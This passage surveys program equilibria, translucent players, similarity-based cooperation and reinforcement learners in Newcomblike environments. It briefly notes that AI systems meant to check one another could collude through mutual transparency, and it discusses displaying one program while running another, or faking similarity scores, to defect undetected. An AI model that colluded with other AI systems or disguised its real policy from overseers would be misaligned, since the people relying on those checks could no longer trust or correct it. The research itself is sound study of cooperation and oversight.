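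Many of these outcomes are unattractive. In one equilibrium Oesterheld describes, one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only 60% of the time. With the payoffs used here, the constant cooperator averages 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and the other player averages 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.8. The constant cooperator accepts this because any other program would trigger defection and leave her with 1. The other player could reduce her own cooperation to one time in three, which would leave the constant cooperator with exactly 1. The other player can't reduce it to zero, because the constant cooperator would then get 0 and would prefer to be punished and get 1.

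The theorem therefore shows that players who can read each other's code can cooperate, but not that they will. It also shows that they can get stuck in mutual defection or a lopsided deal.

Duclaux and colleagues looked at which equilibria a population might reach, using eight programs that included DupocBot, CupodBot, CooperateBot and DefectBot. The equilibria fell into three groups: one with full cooperation, one with full defection, and one in which both players cooperate 11/18 of the time. In simulations where programs with higher payoffs became more common, every population reached full cooperation. Two of the match-ups depend on the open question about proof length, and under the opposite assumption 95.9% of populations reached full cooperation. These results are encouraging but could change with a different choice of programs. In a ten-program version, 97.5% of populations reached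 full cooperation.

Fortnow (2008), in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, extends the folk theorem to programs with loops by discounting payoffs for computation time. He multiplies a player's payoff by δᵗ, where δ is slightly less than 1 and *t* is the number of steps her program takes, so a program that never halts gets nothing. Players can then safely use simulation as a punishment, because an opposing program written to trap the simulation in an endless loop also traps itself.

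In one of Fortnow's examples, each player names a whole number. The larger number wins $100, and a tie pays each player $50. The ordinary game has no equilibrium because whatever number one player names, the other can name a larger one. In Fortnow's program game, each program names 1 if the opponent's text is the expected one. Otherwise it simulates the opponent and names a number one larger than the opponent's. A program that deviates either loses or runs forever, so both players submit the expected programs and get almost $50 each.

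### Catching occasional defectors and handling more players

The folk theorem's programs check for an exact match in source code, so adding a single space makes them fail. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) examines how many of the same outcomes programs can achieve by simulating their opponents instead.

One simulation is sometimes too few, even with two players. In one example, player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2. Sending doubles it to $6, and player 2 then either returns $4 (fair) or keeps everything (greedy). If player 1's program simulates player 2's once and sends the money when the simulated program is fair, a player 2 who is greedy with probability *q* averages (1 − *q*)(2 + 4*q*) dollars. This reaches $2.25 when *q* is 1/4, which beats the $2 she gets by always being fair. If player 1's program runs two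 independent simulations and requires both to be fair, her average becomes (1 − *q*)²(2 + 4*q*), which is never above $2, so honest players have no reason to change their programs.

The obvious extension of GroundedFairBot to three players fails. Each program would simulate two others, each of those would simulate two more, and the simulations would multiply faster than they stop. With ε = 0.1, the process has a 1/9 chance of ever finishing.

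Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers. A program's level is how many numbers come before the first one below ε. At level 0 it acts without simulating anyone. At a higher level it runs all the programs on shortened copies of the list, which puts them on lower levels. The levels limit the depth of simulation from the start. The simulations also give the program something like the history of a repeated game, so it can work out who defected first. Programs of this kind can sustain any outcome that gives every player strictly more than her minimax payoff.

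Without shared random numbers, some outcomes are out of reach. Three pirates have 30 gold pieces, and each gets 10 if all of them cooperate. Pirate 1 can defect and get 14 while the cooperators get nothing. The other two can stop her only by both hiring lawyers, in which case everyone gets 9. Suppose that pirate 1 defects three-quarters of the time. Her program can use its random numbers in such a way that the others each respond at most three-quarters of the time, and they do so independently. Both hire lawyers only 9/16 of the time, so pirate 1 averages

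> 9/16 × 9 + 7/16 × (3/4 × 14 + 1/4 × 10) = 10.75

This is more than the 10 she gets by cooperating. If the other two punish her by defecting instead, she still averages about 10.66. Cooper and colleagues prove that programs that rely only on simulation cannot sustain full cooperation here without shared randomness. CliqueBot-style programs can, because they read the text of pirate 1's program and detect the change every time, even when she happens to cooperate.

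### No program does best against everyone

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* explains why no program is the best reply to every opponent. For any program X, somebody can write an opponent that cooperates with everyone except X.

That opponent treats programs differently based on their code, so one might exclude it and consider only *modal agents*, such as FairBot and PrudentBot. A modal agent's choices depend only on what can be proved about how its opponent plays against it and against a fixed set of simpler modal agents. Three obstacles remain even with this restriction.

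TrollBot cooperates with an opponent only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with DefectBot. Every sensible program defects against DefectBot and so gets at most 1 from TrollBot, while CooperateBot gets 3. More generally, whenever two modal agents treat some modal agent differently, another modal agent cooperates with one of them and defects against the other. An author therefore can't write a program that gets cooperation from every such opponent.

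JustBot cooperates with anyone who provably cooperates with FairBot. It contains FairBot's text, while FairBot refers to its own text. The two programs make the same move against every opponent, but an opponent that cooperates only with the exact text of FairBot will exploit JustBot. No modal agent can do this, so JustBot's safety depends on which opponents it faces.

WaitFairBot comes in a series of versions, and proving that each one cooperates requires stronger axioms than it did for the one before. Any given modal agent that defects against DefectBot will fail to reach mutual cooperation with the later versions, because it can't tell them from DefectBot with the axioms it uses.

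*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* suggests that PrudentBot may be good enough in practice, since programs like TrollBot and JustBot are unlikely to arise naturally. That seems reasonable when each opponent is written to win, but less so in a tournament where an author may enter several programs. Filan realised after one tournament that he should have submitted two extra programs that would cooperate with his main entry and defect against everyone else.

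### Which of these opponents are fair?

The swap test also applies to opponents. An opponent is fair if it always keeps the same action when the player swaps her program for another that acts the same way.

GroundedFairBot's action depends only on how likely the player's program is to cooperate with it, so a player facing it has a decision-determined problem. The bot is close to a Newcomb predictor with a known error rate.

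CliqueBot's choice depends on its opponent's text, not only on how the opponent behaves. A differently worded program could store a copy of CliqueBot's text and cooperate only with opponents whose text matches that copy. This program would act exactly like CliqueBot against every opponent and would cooperate with CliqueBot, but CliqueBot would defect against it. The usual example, in which two differently worded CliqueBots defect against each other, doesn't quite prove the point, because each faces a defector and so could be said to be responding to behaviour.

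FairBot is harder to classify. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* proves that every modal agent treats two opponents alike if PA can prove that they always act alike. But two programs can act alike without PA being able to prove it. A program that cooperates if and only if PA is consistent cooperates with FairBot, but FairBot defects against it because PA can't prove its own consistency. DupocBot also defects against a cooperator whose code is too convoluted for its cooperation to be proved in *k* characters. As in Agent Simulates Predictor, the player can avoid such losses by writing a program that is easy to analyse.

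PrudentBot and TrollBot both respond to how the player would treat DefectBot, which isn't in the game. Neither is fair by the narrow definition, which counts only choices the player faces in the problem. A broader definition counts the player's whole policy and makes both as fair as FairBot, even though TrollBot rewards a program for cooperating with DefectBot, which will never cooperate back. PrudentBot's check at least helps its author, because it identifies opponents that will cooperate whatever she does. Oesterheld says in the interview that most people agree a decision problem should depend on behaviour, but he doesn't think this is enough.

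Cooper and colleagues' definition of a *simulationist* program offers a way to draw the line without circularity. Such a program may use its opponents' code only by running it, and may run it only against the programs in the game or other simulationist programs. The definition builds up from simple cases such as DefectBot, which qualifies because it runs nothing. It excludes CliqueBot and any program that tests its opponents against CliqueBot, since that test would indirectly discriminate by source code as CliqueBot does. It doesn't exclude a simulated version of TrollBot, so a tournament organizer still has to decide which third-party programs entrants may use in their simulations.

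## Deciding what to do when the code is only partly visible

Entrants in a program game can read the opponent's complete text. Outside these games, people usually have much less information about each other, such as a reputation, a leaked memo, or the knowledge that two firms bought the same software. Cooperation can survive on evidence like this, but the more a defector stands to gain, the better the evidence must be.

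### Constrained maximisers

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier worked out how good people's evidence about each other has to be for conditional cooperation to be worthwhile. A *straightforward maximiser* does whatever is best for her given what she expects others to do, so she defects in a Prisoner's Dilemma. A *constrained maximiser* cooperates with people she recognises as constrained maximisers and defects against everyone else.

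*Prisoner Dilemma in maximization constrained* (2021) recounts Gauthier's argument that, when dispositions are transparent, a straightforward maximiser never gets the opportunities that a constrained maximiser gets, because other people's behaviour depends on what they see in her. He therefore rejects the claim that she must do at least as well because she is free to take all the same opportunities and to exploit people as well.

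Real people are only *translucent*. Others can judge their dispositions better than chance, but they make mistakes. To see how many mistakes constrained maximisers can afford, set the payoff for exploiting someone at 1 and the payoff for being exploited at 0. Let *u′* be the payoff without cooperation and *u″* the higher payoff with it. Three probabilities matter:

- *p* is the chance that two constrained maximisers recognise each other when they meet.
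- *q* is the chance that a straightforward maximiser manages to exploit a constrained one when they meet.
- *r* is the constrained maximisers' share of the population.

Everyone gets *u′* by default. A constrained maximiser gains *u″* − *u′* when she meets another and they recognise each other, and loses *u′* when someone exploits her. A straightforward maximiser gains 1 − *u′* when she exploits someone. Their average payoffs are therefore:

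> Constrained: *u′* + *rp*(*u″* − *u′*) − (1 − *r*)*qu′*
>
> Straightforward: *u′* + *rq*(1 − *u′*)

The first is larger when *rp*(*u″* − *u′*) > *rq*(1 − *u′*) + (1 − *r*)*qu′*. Dividing both sides by *rq*(*u″* − *u′*) gives Gauthier's condition:

> *p*/*q* > (1 − *u′*)/(*u″* − *u′*) + (1 − *r*)*u′*/(*r*(*u″* − *u′*))

The first term on the right compares the gain from exploiting with the gain from cooperating. The second covers losses to exploiters and grows as constrained maximisers become rarer.

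With *u′* = 1/3 and *u″* = 2/3, the right-hand side simplifies to 1 + 1/*r*. In a population split evenly between the two types it equals 3, so to do better, constrained maximisers have to recognise each other more than three times as often as straightforward maximisers fool them. If *p* is 2/3 and *q* is 1/5, *p*/*q* is 3.33, and constrained maximisers average about 0.411 while straightforward maximisers average 0.400.

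With the same *p* and *q*, constrained maximisers do better only if they make up more than 3/7 of the population. This matters if everyone chooses a disposition at once, because *r* then depends on their choices. A population made up entirely of either constrained or straightforward maximisers would stay as it is. In *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, Franssen (1994) similarly objects that Gauthier's argument suits a single person joining a population of rule-followers, not two rational people facing each other.

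Franssen also adds accidental exploitation, which the formula leaves out. This can happen when one constrained maximiser recognises another who fails to recognise her, so she cooperates and the other doesn't. With the payoffs above, leaving this out makes constrained maximisers look slightly worse than they are, because an exploiter and victim get a total of 1, while two people who don't cooperate get a total of only 2/3.

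The main objection to Gauthier concerns the moment of choice. Suppose a constrained maximiser's partner has recognised her and already cooperated. Defecting would now give her a utility of 1 instead of *u″*. In *Two Gauthiers?*, MacIntosh divides Gauthier's case into two claims, that it is rational to acquire the disposition and that it is rational to act on it once acquired. A critic can accept the first and reject the second. Gauthier answers that whether an act is rational depends on the disposition behind it. If no other disposition would bring a person more utility, then acting on the one she has is rational, even when a different act would have brought her more.

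This dispute is much like the one over whether to pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker. Gauthier's answer has the awkward consequence that any disposition becomes rational if the environment rewards it strongly enough, including choosing options by alphabetical order for an hour to save one's daughter.

### Plans that might leak

Gauthier's model describes what others can see of a person's character. *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (Halpern and Pass, 2013) considers what others might learn about a change of plan. Suppose two firms each decide whether to sue the other. Suing brings a small gain *g*, and being sued costs a much larger amount *L*. If plans can't leak, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma and both firms sue.

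Each firm has to discuss its plan with its board, however, and word may get out. Suppose a firm believes that a plan to sue would reach the other firm with probability ε, and that the other firm would then sue too. If the other firm would otherwise hold back, suing is worth *g* − ε*L* on average and holding back is worth nothing. The firm therefore holds back when

> ε*L* > *g*

If suing gains $1 million and being sued costs $20 million, a more than 5% chance of a leak is enough to deter suing. Halpern and Pass say that two countries might both benefit from spying on each other.

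In ordinary game theory, a player who considers switching strategies assumes that everyone else's strategy stays the same. A translucent player evaluates each alternative using her beliefs about what the others would do if she switched to it, then compares it with her current strategy. The ordinary definition of rationality is the special case in which her beliefs about the others are the same whether or not she switches.

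Halpern and Pass decided not to add leaks to the game as explicit moves, because the reaction to a leak could itself leak and provoke another reaction, with no natural end. It would also be unclear what it means for a firm to "intend" to sue if it might change its plan after the next leak.

This approach needs much less visibility than a program game, but it also rules out much less. Suppose everyone is rational, believes that the others would stay rational even if she switched strategies, and so on. If players can otherwise believe anything about how others would react, a strategy is excluded only when its best outcome is worse than the worst outcome of some alternative. The same test is then repeated on the strategies that remain. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the best outcome of cooperating is mutual cooperation, which is better than mutual defection, the worst outcome of defecting. Cooperation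 therefore always survives, but so does defection. The firms might even show restraint because they fear a leak that would never happen.

In *Translucent Players*, Capraro and Halpern (2016) use the idea to explain why people cooperate in experiments where defecting pays more. Someone about to defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma may believe that the other player will sense her guilt. Capraro and Halpern represent this as a probability that others detect a switch from cooperating to defecting. When that probability is zero, their model reduces to standard game theory.

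It also matters how likely the player thinks her opponent is to cooperate, because a leak can only change the behaviour of someone who was going to cooperate. If a firm is only 50% sure that the other would hold back without a leak, a leak has half the expected effect, and its probability has to exceed 10% instead of 5%.

### A score of how similar two programs are

*Perfect Prediction in Minkowski Spacetime* (2019) places translucency between ordinary game theory, where players choose independently, and perfect prediction. It also describes Douglas Hofstadter's "superrational" players, who know that they will make the same choice in a symmetric game. They therefore compare only the outcomes in which both do the same thing, and so cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. This reasoning doesn't settle what to do when the opponent is only similar.

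Oesterheld, Treutlein, Grosse and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, study programs that see a single number, a noisy score of how different the two programs are. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating gives the other player *G* points and defecting gives oneself 1 point. Each player submits a threshold θ, and her program cooperates if the score it sees is at most θ. The score is

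> |θ₁ − θ₂| + noise

where each program's noise is drawn separately and evenly from 0 to 1. If both players submit a threshold of 1, both programs always cooperate. For *G* = 3, this is what one player gets by submitting something else while her opponent stays at 1:

| Her threshold | Her program cooperates | Opponent's program cooperates | Her average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 100% | 75% | 2.25 |
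| 1 | 100% | 100% | 3 |
| 0.75 | 50% | 75% | 2.75 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% | 2.50 |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 1 |

She does best by matching her opponent. If she lowers her threshold by a small amount *d*, the programs become less similar, and the opponent's rate of cooperation falls by *d*. Her own rate falls by 2*d*, because the difference between the programs grows and her threshold is lower. She gains 2*d* from cooperating less and loses *G* × *d* from her opponent cooperating less, so cooperation is stable only if *G* is at least 2. At *G* = 1.5 the game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma, but cooperation based on this score is not stable.

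Programs that share a threshold of 0.5 are also in equilibrium, and each cooperates half the time. Any other shared threshold between 0 and 1 is also an equilibrium, as is mutual defection.

Making the noise in the scores ten times larger has no effect on cooperation, because the players can multiply their thresholds by ten. The shape of the noise distribution matters more. If the noise has no upper limit, no threshold guarantees cooperation even between exact copies, and programs that cooperate regardless of the score give the other player a reason to defect. With normally distributed noise and *G* = 2, the players must submit the same threshold, which can't be higher than the most likely noise value, so they cooperate at most half the time.

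Faked scores do more damage to cooperation. Oesterheld and colleagues consider players who try to make the opponent's program receive a difference of zero. Suppose both players use a threshold of 1 and an attempt to fake the score fails with probability *h*. A player who switches to always defecting gains 1 point but loses *G* × *h* points on average, because her opponent notices the switch only when the fake fails. With *G* = 3, full cooperation survives only if at least a third of the attempts fail.

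*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) defines similarity as a number *b* from 0 to 1. A player chooses as if her opponent will match her choice with probability *b* and otherwise stick to a fixed choice. In the game above, a player who cooperates then gives up 1 point for an expected gain of *b* × *G* points, so both players cooperate if *b* is above 1/*G* and defect if *b* is lower. Under the leak, the faked score and this measure of similarity, cooperation holds when the loss from the other player's defection, multiplied by the chance that one's own defection triggers it, exceeds the gain from defecting. Cooperation in the 2023 game also requires *G* to be at least 2, because a player there can lower her threshold gradually.

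Oesterheld and colleagues also prove a folk theorem. Any outcome that gives both players at least their minimax payoffs is an equilibrium under some way of scoring the difference between their programs, even if the score can only be 0 or 1. The proof is less impressive than this sounds, because its score is 0 only when the players submit exactly the expected programs. In effect, the scoring function makes the comparison that CliqueBot makes in its own code.

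A more useful result holds for natural scores in symmetric games where each player's action adds a fixed amount to each payoff, as in the game above. The score has to treat the players alike, be lowest for copies, and give little information when it is high. Any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on then gives both players the same payoff, which rules out the unequal payoffs that full access to source code allows. If one player were getting less, she could do better by submitting a copy of the other's program.

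Finding the cooperative equilibria is harder than proving that they exist. Oesterheld and colleagues trained pairs of neural networks on a more complex Prisoner's Dilemma, in which mutual cooperation gives each player −1 and mutual defection gives each −5. When the networks took turns learning to respond to each other, all 26 runs ended with at least one network below −5. When each network was first trained to do well against copies of itself and against random networks, 26 of 28 runs reached partial cooperation, and the average payoff was about −2.77. The networks cooperated almost fully after this initial training but cooperated less once they trained against each other.

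### A belief in place of the code

Duclaux and colleagues generalise these signals with a *transparency map* τ, which takes the opponent's program and returns a probability distribution over the programs she might have submitted. The player's program receives this distribution instead of the opponent's code and uses it as its belief about the opponent. If τ always returns the same distribution, it gives no information about the opponent's program, and choosing a program amounts to choosing an action in the ordinary game. If τ puts probability 1 on the opponent's actual program, the result is the program game with full access.

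Programs from the full-access game need a rule for acting on beliefs about the other program's code. For each program in its belief, the modified DupocBot searches for a proof that this program would cooperate with it. It then adds up the probabilities of the programs for which it finds a proof, and cooperates if the total is at least α, its level of *caution*.

Suppose the agent's belief puts 70% on DupocBot, 20% on CupodBot and 10% on DefectBot, and only DupocBot passes. The agent cooperates if α is 0.7 or less. If the opponent is DefectBot, the agent gets exploited, which can't happen to the original DupocBot. The proofs are still correct, but they may be about the wrong program. They also show only what a candidate would do if it knew whom it faced, while the real opponent has only a belief about that.

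Revealing more about a program doesn't necessarily help players cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues say that a player has *undetectable deviations* if, whatever program she submits, she could replace it with one that takes any action she likes and looks the same to her opponent. They prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, every equilibrium in which nobody randomises over programs has the same outcome as an equilibrium of the ordinary game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that outcome is mutual defection. A signal that reveals a program's length, author and programming language might identify the program almost completely, but it doesn't support cooperation if a defecting program could match all three.

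A program tested by someone who hasn't read its code can pass every test and still defect on an input that nobody tested. Duclaux and colleagues conclude that tests deter defection only if the program can't distinguish a test from the real game.

### What happened as transparency rose

Duclaux and colleagues then varied transparency by computer, using the eight programs from their experiments with full access. Mutual cooperation pays 2, mutual defection 0, exploiting 3 and being exploited −1. They built transparency maps from a distance *d* between programs. When the opponent submits π, the belief gives each program π′ a probability proportional to

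> exp(−*d*(π, π′)/*T*)

Programs close to the real one therefore get more probability. A small *T* concentrates the belief around the real program, and a large *T* spreads it evenly. The distance between two programs is either behavioural or syntactic. The *behavioural* distance is the number of opponents in the library against which the two programs act differently. The *syntactic* distance is the number of edits needed to turn one program's code, represented as a tree, into the other's, divided by the size of the larger tree.

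To compare the two kinds of map, they measured transparency, the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removes on average. Eight equally likely programs give 3 bits of uncertainty, so at a transparency of 0.5 the signal removes an average of 1.5 bits. They tested every transparency level from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, at nine levels of caution. At each setting they listed all the equilibria and simulated populations in which successful programs spread, starting from random mixtures.

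For the six highest levels of caution, the lowest transparency at which full cooperation became an equilibrium was:

| Caution α | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural signals | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 1 |
| Syntactic signals | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 1 |

Cooperation appears abruptly as transparency rises. With behavioural signals and α = 0.8, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 is mutual defection. At 0.48, full cooperation becomes possible and every simulated population reaches it, even though mutual defection is still an equilibrium. The same happened at each threshold in the table. Below the thresholds, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges with behavioural signals. In those ranges, they kept cycling among four programs, and both players cooperated about 20% of the time.

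Syntactic signals need less transparency than the other kind at low caution, but more at 0.8 and 0.9. The last column follows from the maps' formula, which gives every program some probability unless *T* is zero, so a program that requires certainty needs full transparency.

The thresholds also depend on the open question about proof length that affects some of these match-ups. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still leads to full cooperation. But when caution is high, cooperative equilibria also exist at some low levels of transparency, though not at the levels in between.

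A more serious limitation is that players could choose only from the eight programs, none of which is a copy of DupocBot with a small edit that makes it defect. Such a program would be very close to DupocBot by the syntactic measure, so letting players write one would probably raise the syntactic thresholds. The behavioural measure should be less vulnerable to such edits, because a program that defects more often is also further from DupocBot by that measure.

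Duclaux and colleagues are interested in transparency partly because of AI systems that are meant to check one another. Cooperation between such systems would be collusion, which a designer would want to prevent.

### When the displayed code is not the code that runs

All these models assume that what others observe is connected to what will actually make the choice. In a program game, the assumption is that the displayed code is the code that runs. Suppose instead that player 1 displays program *d* but runs program *p*. Her opponent's program *q* reads *d*, so her payoff is

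> *u*₁(*p*(*q*), *q*(*d*))

Unlike in the ordinary program game, a player can change *p*, the program she runs, without changing *q*(*d*), her opponent's response to the program she displays. If she displays DupocBot and runs DefectBot, she gets 5 from an opponent that would have punished DefectBot if it had seen the code. The opponent's proof that DupocBot cooperates is still valid, but DupocBot isn't the program she runs. If both players can do this, both can deviate undetected, and mutual defection is the only equilibrium left.

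The other models fail in different ways. Koons (1994) describes Gauthier's central argument as relying on the fact that being a constrained maximiser makes others more likely to take you for one. If straightforward maximisers learn to imitate constrained ones perfectly, *q* rises to *p* and the ratio *p*/*q* falls to 1, which can never meet Gauthier's condition because the condition's first term is already greater than 1. Similarly, leaks are no threat to a firm that can leak a false plan, and a program learns nothing from a similarity score that is always zero.

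Even an honest display of a program's code may not be enough to predict what it will do. A program could consist of one line that fetches a message from its author and follows the instructions in it. Its code is fully visible, but the author makes the decision. An opponent that simulates the program might receive "cooperate" during the simulation and "defect" in the real game. DupocBot is safer here because it would find no proof that the program cooperates, and would therefore defect.

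A tournament organiser can solve most of this by collecting the programs, showing each one to the others, running those same files and blocking outside messages. Oesterheld and colleagues similarly imagine a mediator who supplies the similarity score. Without such a person, players can still rely on checks that are good enough. The usual payoffs are 3 for mutual cooperation, 5 for exploiting and 1 for mutual defection. If a check catches a swapped program with probability *v*, and the opponent then defects, swapping has an average payoff of *v* × 1 + (1 − *v*) × 5. This is more than the 3 from mutual cooperation unless the check catches at least half of all swaps.

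## Running the tests on learning agents and language models

Most of the agents discussed so far are short programs written to illustrate a point. Modern AI systems usually learn what to do from experience or text, and nobody can find their decision theory by reading their code. Researchers have tested several such systems in environments that respond to an agent's policy or code.

On each turn, a reinforcement-learning agent receives an observation and a numerical reward, then picks an action. It tries to collect as much reward as possible over time. Usually nobody tells it the rules. The player in Newcomb's problem knows how the predictor works, but a learning agent that loses may never have found out how much reward its choices would bring.

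### Environments that simulate the learner

An ordinary environment works out the next observation and reward from the history of observations, rewards and actions. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning*, by Samuel Alexander and three colleagues, adds the agent itself as an input:

> Ordinary environment: μ(history)
>
> Extended environment: μ(agent, history)

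An extended environment can run the agent on a history that never happened and base the reward on the result. Rewinding an ordinary environment and running the agent through a second history wouldn't be equivalent, because the agent would remember the first.

Alexander and colleagues argue that rewards in these environments often look random to an agent that ignores its own hypothetical behaviour. They therefore propose to measure how self-reflective an agent is by its weighted performance across all of them:

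> Υ(agent) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(agent, μ)

V is the agent's total reward in environment μ, and this total has to lie between −1 and 1. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for μ, so simple environments count most. This resembles scoring a theory by weighting each problem by how often it comes up, but with simplicity in place of frequency. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can find K(μ) for every μ. The score also depends on the programming language used to measure length.

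Two agents that never behave differently can get different scores. The proof uses an environment that pays at most once, at the start:

```
def reward(agent, turn):
    if turn == 1 and agent("you pressed b and got 0") == "a":
        return 1
    return 0
```

One agent always presses a. A second agent does the same, but would press b again if it had pressed b on its first turn. Since it never presses b on its first turn, the two agents behave identically in ordinary environments. In this environment, however, the first agent gets 1 and the second gets 0. If the environment can be written briefly enough in the language used, it gets nearly all the weight in the overall score, so the agents' overall scores differ too.

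The winner ignores all its inputs, so it isn't reflecting on anything. A good result in one extended environment is not evidence of self-reflection. The argument for the measure is about the average over many environments, and nobody has proved that a high average requires self-reflection.

### Tempting Button

In Tempting Button, one of the examples, a button appears at random on a quarter of the turns. On the other turns, the environment simulates the agent with the same history but with a button in view, and bases the reward on what the simulated agent does. The agent's real action on those turns doesn't affect the reward.

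| | Pushes, or would push | Doesn't push, or wouldn't |
|---|---|---|
| Button (25% of turns) | +1 | −1 |
| No button (75% of turns) | −1 | +1 |

Always pushing averages 0.25 × 1 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.5 per turn. Never pushing averages +0.5. In general, an agent that pushes with probability *p* averages 0.5 − *p*. Alexander and colleagues ran four standard learning algorithms for 100,000 turns each, five times over:

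| Learner | Average reward per turn | Push rate that would give this average |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | −0.449 | 95% |
| DQN | −0.467 | 97% |
| A2C | −0.498 | nearly 100% |
| PPO | −0.242 | 74% |

All four did worse than an agent that tosses a coin whenever it sees a button, which would average zero reward. When a button is in view, pushing it earns 2 more than leaving it alone. The penalty for pushing comes on turns without a button, when the agent's actions make no difference, so a learner that credits rewards to its recent actions doesn't connect the penalty to pushing. A CDT agent that knew the rules would also push, because pushing has no bad effects now or later. The problem is close to counterfactual mugging, where the payoff on tails depends on what the agent would do on heads.

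Alexander and colleagues write that an agent without introspection seems to have no way of realising what the rewards depend on. That seems too strong, because an agent could leave every button alone for a thousand turns, push every button for the next thousand, and compare the averages. It would discover that never pushing earns a higher average reward, and it wouldn't need to think about its hypothetical behaviour to do so. The experiment therefore shows that these learners keep track of the wrong thing, which isn't quite the same as failing to self-reflect.

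### Freezing in situations that cannot happen

The same paper describes a modification called the *reality check*. Before acting, the modified agent checks whether it would have taken each of the actions recorded in its history. If it would have, it acts as usual; otherwise, it repeats its first action forever. In real life the actions always match, so the modification only changes the agent's behaviour in simulations that give it a history it could not have produced.

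This helps in an environment that rewards the agent for acting as it would have if all its past rewards had been zero. The altered history almost certainly contains actions that a learner receiving only zeros would not have taken. The simulated agent detects this mismatch and freezes. From then on, the environment rewards the real agent for repeating its first action, which is easy to learn.

To test this, Alexander and colleagues combined that environment with CartPole, a standard exercise in balancing a pole on a moving cart. In effect, the agent had two joysticks that differed only in colour, and it lost points whenever it didn't use the one it would have used if all its rewards had been zero. In ten runs of 10,000 episodes each, the reality check significantly improved the results of both DQN and PPO. It also helped both in a second environment, which rewarded the agent for acting as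 if it learned half as fast.

The modified agents score higher because their hypothetical behaviour is now trivial to predict, but they don't understand their situation any better. The reality check also can't help in Tempting Button, because adding a button to the latest observation leaves all the agent's earlier actions consistent with its policy. The simulated agent therefore doesn't freeze and keeps pushing the button.

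Whether these tests are fair depends on which hypothetical behaviour they reward or punish. Tempting Button seems fair even by a narrow standard, because the agent regularly meets buttons and its rewards depend only on what it does or would do when it sees one. The environment in the proof is much harder to defend, because it rewards the agent for what it would do in a situation that its choices rule out. A designer who expects nobody to simulate her agent has no reason to care what it would do in that situation.

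The formal definition at least prevents a computable environment from treating two programs with the same policy differently. The environment that halves the learning rate is hard to reconcile with this, because it has to find the rate in the agent's program. A lookup table could have the same policy as a learner but no learning rate.

### When the reward depends on the policy

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) begins with the example of a self-driving car that chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which it has chosen, so they treat it the same either way. Careful days have fewer accidents, which presumably outweighs the longer journeys.

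The maker then sells many careful cars. Other drivers learn that these cars rarely take risks and start cutting them off, as people have reportedly done to real self-driving cars. Journeys become much longer, and some of the safety benefit disappears. The original experiment tested careful driving for only a day, so it did not measure the effect of being known to drive carefully.

Bell and colleagues model such cases as *Newcomblike decision processes*, in which rewards and what happens next can depend on the agent's policy as well as its action. The policy here gives a probability for each action. As in Aaronson's variant of Newcomb's problem, their predictor fills the opaque box with the agent's own probability *p* of one-boxing. The full box is worth 10 and the transparent box is worth 5:

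| Probability of one-boxing | Reward for one box | Reward for both | Policy's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| ½ | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

In every row, taking both boxes gives 5 more reward. But the policy's average reward is 5 + 5*p*, so the best policy is always to take only one box.

Bell and colleagues study *value-based* learners, which keep a running estimate of each action's reward and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. They prove that if such a learner settles on a policy, that policy must be *ratifiable*, meaning that every action it takes is the best one available, given that the agent follows the policy. The proof assumes that the learner keeps trying every action and that its estimates become accurate once its policy settles. If another action brought more reward under the settled policy, the estimates would eventually reflect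 this, and the learner would switch.

In Newcomb's problem, only two-boxing is ratifiable. A learner that starts by one-boxing most of the time gets 5 more when it takes both boxes, so it shifts towards two-boxing, which lowers the payoff of both options. It ends up with 5 per game when it could have had 10. A learner that stops exploring can do better by luck if it settles on one box and so never discovers that taking both would pay more.

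A ratifiable policy can be poor even when a good one is also ratifiable. Suppose the agent and a partner who follows the same policy each choose *a* or *b*. Each gets 2 if both choose *a*, 1 if both choose *b*, and 0 otherwise. Always choosing *b* is ratifiable, because an agent that switched to *a* while its partner still chose *b* would get 0. A learner can therefore get stuck choosing *b*.

A causal decision theorist may see nothing wrong with the result in Newcomb's problem, since some philosophers regard ratifiability as a requirement of rationality. But the theorem doesn't much support causal decision theory either. It holds because these learners estimate the value of each action, and they would behave the same way whichever theory of choice was right. Bell and colleagues cite other work in which learners that estimate the value of whole policies usually converge to the best policy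 they consider.

A Newcomblike decision process is a fair test in one important respect, because two programs with the same action probabilities face the same rewards. Many of the results also require rewards to change smoothly with those probabilities, which is realistic if the environment estimates them by sampling the agent's behaviour. This requirement excludes predictors like Omega in drnickbone's ten-box problem, which reads the exact probabilities and moves the whole prize when they change slightly.

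### Learners that never settle

Every process with smoothly changing rewards has a ratifiable policy, but a learner may be unable to reach it. In Death in Damascus, a man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Death predicts his policy and goes to each city with the same probability as the man. Surviving is worth 10. If the man stays with probability *d*, staying is worth 10(1 − *d*) on average and fleeing is worth 10*d*. The only ratifiable policy is to toss a fair coin. This is also the best policy, with an average reward of 5.

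An *ε-greedy* learner can't do this. It almost always takes the action with the highest estimated value, and tries the alternative with a small probability that shrinks over time. Whenever it favours Damascus, Death goes there too, and Aleppo looks better on the rare occasions the learner tries it. Eventually the learner switches to Aleppo, and the same thing happens in reverse. Even if it spends half its days in each city, it dies on nearly all of them, because Death responds to its current policy, not its long-run average.

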